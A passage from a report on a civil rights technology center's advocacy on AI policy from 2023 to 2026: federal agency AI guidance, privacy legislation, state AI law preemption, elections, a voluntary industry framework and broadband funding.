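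Axios previewed the event as a meeting of congressional, regulatory and industry leaders. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was the only technology company with a speaker on the program. Broadband, one of the Center's three policy areas, had no session.

### Federal agencies' use of AI

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered the federal government's own use of AI. The White House budget office then published a draft memo telling agencies how to carry it out. On 5 December, the Leadership Conference (2023) filed comments on the draft, together with the Center and dozens of other organizations.

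The signers liked most of the draft. It singled out "rights-impacting" AI, such as software that helps decide who gets public benefits. Agencies would have to assess and test these systems before using them, monitor them afterwards, consult affected groups and give people a way to challenge a result. The signers asked the budget office to keep all of this, along with a requirement to consider disparate impact.

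The signers were more worried about waivers, which let each agency's chief AI officer exempt a system from the safeguards. They asked that waivers expire, and that agencies publish them and reconsider them if evidence of harm emerged. They also wanted the public to be able to ask an agency to classify a system as rights-impacting.

The coalition also wanted the memo to cover federal grants clearly. State and local governments make most decisions about public benefits, so rules that bound only federal agencies would miss many of the people the coalition was worried about. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum* (2024), the Leadership Conference and eight other organizations also asked the budget office to state explicitly that law enforcement and immigration agencies had to comply.

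The budget office released the final memo on 28 March 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI* (2024). Agencies now had to tell people when AI led to a decision against them, such as a denial of benefits, and stop using any system whose risks they could not reduce to an acceptable level. In The Leadership Conference's *OMB Guidance Is Major Milestone in Advancing Equitable, Civil Rights Informed Future* (2024), Wiley was pleased to see "priorities from the civil rights community" in the memo.

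The Center later went further, writing in The Leadership Conference's *Building an AI Future That Is Safe for All of Us* that the memo reflected the groups' feedback. But the draft already contained much of what the Center praised. The comments may have helped protect those parts, though that would be hard to prove. The requested changes seem to have been less successful, since the Center said in the same post that it would watch how agencies used waivers and whether the rules reached grants to states. The ACLU said more bluntly that exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement "significantly undercut" the protections.

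President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and told the budget office to revise the memo. In March, the Leadership Conference and 11 other groups signed a letter, led by the ACLU (2025), asking the office to keep the safeguards and the public inventories of agencies' AI systems. The signers chose arguments that might appeal to the new administration. They pointed out that Congress had required the inventories by law and that Trump himself had introduced them in 2020.

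The replacement memo came out on 3 April, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found that agencies still had to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, assess its effects and allow for human intervention. They had until April 2026 to bring these systems into compliance or shut them down. Agencies now had to disclose waivers publicly, which the Center had requested 16 months earlier, though nothing suggests that the Trump administration was responding to that request.

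The new list of high-impact uses left out election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent. Brookings mostly compared procedures and did not discuss the 2024 requirement that the Center valued most, to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. Tests of overall accuracy would not necessarily reveal such discrimination.

### Privacy and research bills

The Center had fewer opportunities in Congress. When Schumer's working group published its AI roadmap in May 2024, Wiley called it "a first small step". She welcomed its support for limiting the data companies collect and for giving workers a say, but complained that its emphasis on innovation and industry overshadowed the harm AI could do. Her full response is in The Leadership Conference's *AI Roadmap Reflects a Step Toward Bipartisanship, Congress Must Do More*.

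The American Privacy Rights Act, a bipartisan House bill, was a more concrete test. Early drafts would have banned using personal data to discriminate and let people sue companies that broke the law. On 20 June 2024, a new draft omitted the civil rights section. It also removed a right to opt out of important decisions made by algorithm, according to Akin Gump's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* (2024).

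Five days later, the Leadership Conference and more than 50 other organizations asked the House Energy and Commerce Committee to postpone its markup, the session at which members amend and vote on a bill. The Leadership Conference's *Civil Society Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee Leadership* (2024) said the bill should not advance unless the committee restored the missing provisions. The groups argued that companies now use personal data to decide who gets a job or a mortgage, so a privacy law that does not address discrimination misses the worst abuses.

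The committee canceled the markup on 27 June. The Center took this as a response to the letter and announced it under the headline *House Energy and Commerce Leadership Heed Calls from Civil Rights Leaders* (The Leadership Conference, 2024). TechTarget's *Data privacy legislation delayed as backlash grows* also attributed the cancellation to criticism from civil liberties groups.

Other evidence suggests a different cause. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, had a reporter at the session and described many factors, most notably a dispute between the committee's Republican chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, and her party's House leaders. Rodgers was still publicly promoting the bill minutes before a staff member called off the session, so the letter had evidently not changed her mind. Many Republicans also disliked the right to sue, which the Center counted among its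 victories. The civil rights groups got the delay they wanted, but probably mainly because of people who wanted a weaker bill.

Congress has still not passed a comprehensive privacy law. By the Center's count, 19 states have one, and only two of those explicitly forbid discriminatory uses of data. Insisting on civil rights provisions had a downside, because even the weaker bill would have given people in the other states some control over their data. The coalition responds that a national law without those provisions could have become permanent.

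The Center also backed the Expanding AI Voices Act, a bipartisan bill to fund AI research at historically Black colleges, tribal colleges and other institutions that serve minority students. It celebrated when the House Science Committee approved the bill, an early step toward becoming law. In The Leadership Conference's *The Center for Civil Rights and Tech Celebrates Advancement*, Bagchi noted that none of the nine AI bills the committee approved that day included safeguards against civil rights violations. Research funding was easier for both parties to support than limits on how companies use AI.

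### The fight over state AI laws

In 2025 the Center's main task in Congress became stopping a bill that would preempt, or override, state and local AI laws. On 22 May, the House passed a budget package with a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. A Senate committee then changed the provision to make states choose between regulating AI and receiving federal broadband money.

Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) reported on 12 June that about 60 organizations had signed the Leadership Conference's letter against the ban. The signers warned that the ban could block Colorado's AI Act, a broad 2024 law, as well as laws in Colorado, Washington and Virginia that require testing or accuracy standards for facial recognition. They argued that because the ban covered "automated decision systems", it might stop states from applying even ordinary civil rights and consumer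 laws to decisions made by computer. They believed no amendment could fix the ban.

Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn tried a compromise version of the ban. The Leadership Conference also opposed that version and told senators it would count the vote in its ratings of their records. On 30 June, the Leadership Conference (2025) urged them to back an amendment to remove the ban altogether. Blackburn was now also sponsoring that amendment, a sign that the compromise had collapsed.

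The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The Leadership Conference had organized a large part of the opposition, but many others also opposed the ban. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quoted its letter alongside the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Axios reported a backlash from both Republican and Democratic states. Given the wide margin, the vote probably had several causes, each of which would have been enough on its own.

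After another attempt in Congress failed, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut off some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones. Wiley joined seven other civil rights leaders in a statement published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. They argued that a president cannot preempt state law by order because only an act of Congress can. They also cited a poll in which 81% of voters agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", though that wording invites agreement.

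The industry argues for one national rule on grounds of cost and consistency. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, made this case on 1 December 2026. Schruers said that states may define AI products differently or make conflicting demands, such as requiring companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they need to do it. In his view, small businesses would find this hardest to afford, and some services might withdraw from a state rather than comply.

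The civil rights groups don't object to a national rule as such. Wiley has asked Congress for strong federal protections, and said the coalition could never support a ban on local protections "while there are no federal safeguards to ...". The NAACP's president, Derrick Johnson, wanted federal law to "raise the floor", with Congress setting a minimum that states could exceed.

A floor would not give companies the consistency they want, since they would still have to track every state with stricter rules. The industry's argument is strongest for rules on building and testing a model, because a developer sells the same model everywhere. It is weaker for rules on how employers and landlords use the software, because they already work under employment and housing laws that vary from state to state.

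The leading House bill makes a similar distinction. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have required large developers to address "catastrophic" risks and barred states for three years from passing or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

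Their bill is now the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States could still apply their general laws and regulate those who use AI. On 19 November, Trahan proposed also preserving any state law more protective than the bill. The definition of "developer" matters a lot to the civil rights groups because, if it covers a firm that adapts a general model to rank job applicants, a state might be unable to require an outside audit of the firm's product.

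No federal statute had preempted state AI laws by the end of November 2026. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law already overrides parts of laws like Colorado's, which EPIC disputes. Colorado's governor had already signed a replacement for that state's law in May, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it but before any court ruled. The new law is based mainly on notice, and EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The civil rights groups therefore won the Senate vote but lost much of a law they had fought to protect. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which should help supporters of a floor.

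### Elections and company conduct

Wiley testified on AI and elections before the Senate Rules Committee on 27 September 2023, less than three weeks after the launch, according to a Leadership Conference list of documents. By May 2024 she was backing three bills before the same committee, on deceptive AI content, on transparency in political ads and on guidance for election officials. She thought AI might help reach voters but feared it would spread voting disinformation faster. Congress passed none of the bills before the November election.

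In June 2024 the Center sent technology companies a letter demanding that they protect voters against disinformation. It also offered voters an online guide in English and Spanish. The Leadership Conference lists several later appeals, including a letter to Meta on content moderation in May 2025 and an open letter to technology companies in January 2026. It lists no company commitments in reply, whereas in 2018 Facebook had at least agreed to a civil rights audit. Meanwhile, the FTC was collecting complaints about the opposite problem, "tech censorship", and the Center submitted comments on that too.

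The Center tried a more cooperative approach with Center for Civil Rights and Technology's *The Innovation Framework* (2025), a 36-page guide for companies that fund, build or use AI. It consulted leading AI companies, civil rights groups and its own advisory council on the contents from fall 2024. The guide sets out four values:

- Civil and Human Rights by Design: companies build in nondiscrimination, privacy and accessibility from the start.
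- AI Is a Tool, Not the Solution: software cannot fix the underlying causes of a social problem.
- Humans Are Integral to AI: a person remains responsible for decisions that affect other people.
- Innovation Must Be Sustainable: the benefits last and reach everyone, without excessive social or environmental costs.

Ten "pillars" turn these values into instructions for each stage of a product's life. Developers should define what a system is for before building it, and should not license it for other uses. They should pay the community members they consult, and should train on private personal data only if the people concerned have opted in. Developers and the companies that use their systems should each check for unjustified differences between groups before and after release. If they can't reduce the harm, they should retire the system.

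One of the Center's examples is a program that helped manage health care for 200 million Americans. It used past spending to estimate how sick people were. Black patients had less access to care, so less money had been spent on them, and they had to be sicker than white patients to get the same referrals. As with the pretrial tools that forecast arrests, the problem was what the software predicted. Researchers cut the bias by 84% when they used better measures of health.

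The Center also argues that fair AI is good business, because a biased system picks the wrong customers and employees. That is often true, but the health care program fits the argument poorly. An insurer may want to predict spending, so a spending forecast can serve it well and still misjudge who needs care. Companies will sometimes need a legal duty to make their systems fair, as well as a business reason.

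In The Leadership Conference's *New Framework from the Center for Civil Rights and Technology* (2025), Bagchi said companies could start using the guide immediately instead of waiting for Congress or the White House. Tech Brew's *A new AI development framework puts civil rights first* (2025) likewise presented it as a way to fill a gap in federal standards. But the guide is voluntary, and it does not specify how large a difference between groups is too large. Its licensing advice also suits a tenant-screening product better than a general-purpose model, which developers sell partly because customers can find their own uses for it. The Center called the guide a first step and planned assessment tools to make compliance easier to measure.

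In September 2026 the Center returned to industry accountability with *Our Tech, Our Future*, a collection of seven essays by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues. The collection still covers hiring and voting, but it also has essays on where companies put data centers and on immigration enforcement's use of surveillance technology. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee wrote the essay on why state law matters. Burrows, no longer at the EEOC, advises employers to test a hiring tool on their own data, involve workers in the decision, and question vendors even if the vendors are unlikely to reveal much. Montoya-Boyer's opening letter repeats the business argument, calling civil rights "a catalyst for growth".

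### Broadband

The Affordable Connectivity Program took up to $30 a month off most eligible households' internet bills. The Center's page lists a November 2023 letter supporting the program, which was then running out of money. The amendment that Bagchi backed the following spring did not save it, and the subsidy ended on 1 June 2024.

The Center published two more papers on the program in early 2025, after it had closed. The Leadership Conference says that more than 24 million people in the United States still lack access to good broadband. Broadband money was also used as leverage in the dispute over state AI laws, first in the Senate's version of the ban and then in Trump's executive order. That money came from programs to extend internet service, not from the lost subsidy. Still, two of the Center's priorities were now in conflict, because a state that kept its protections against algorithmic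 discrimination could lose funds for getting its residents online.
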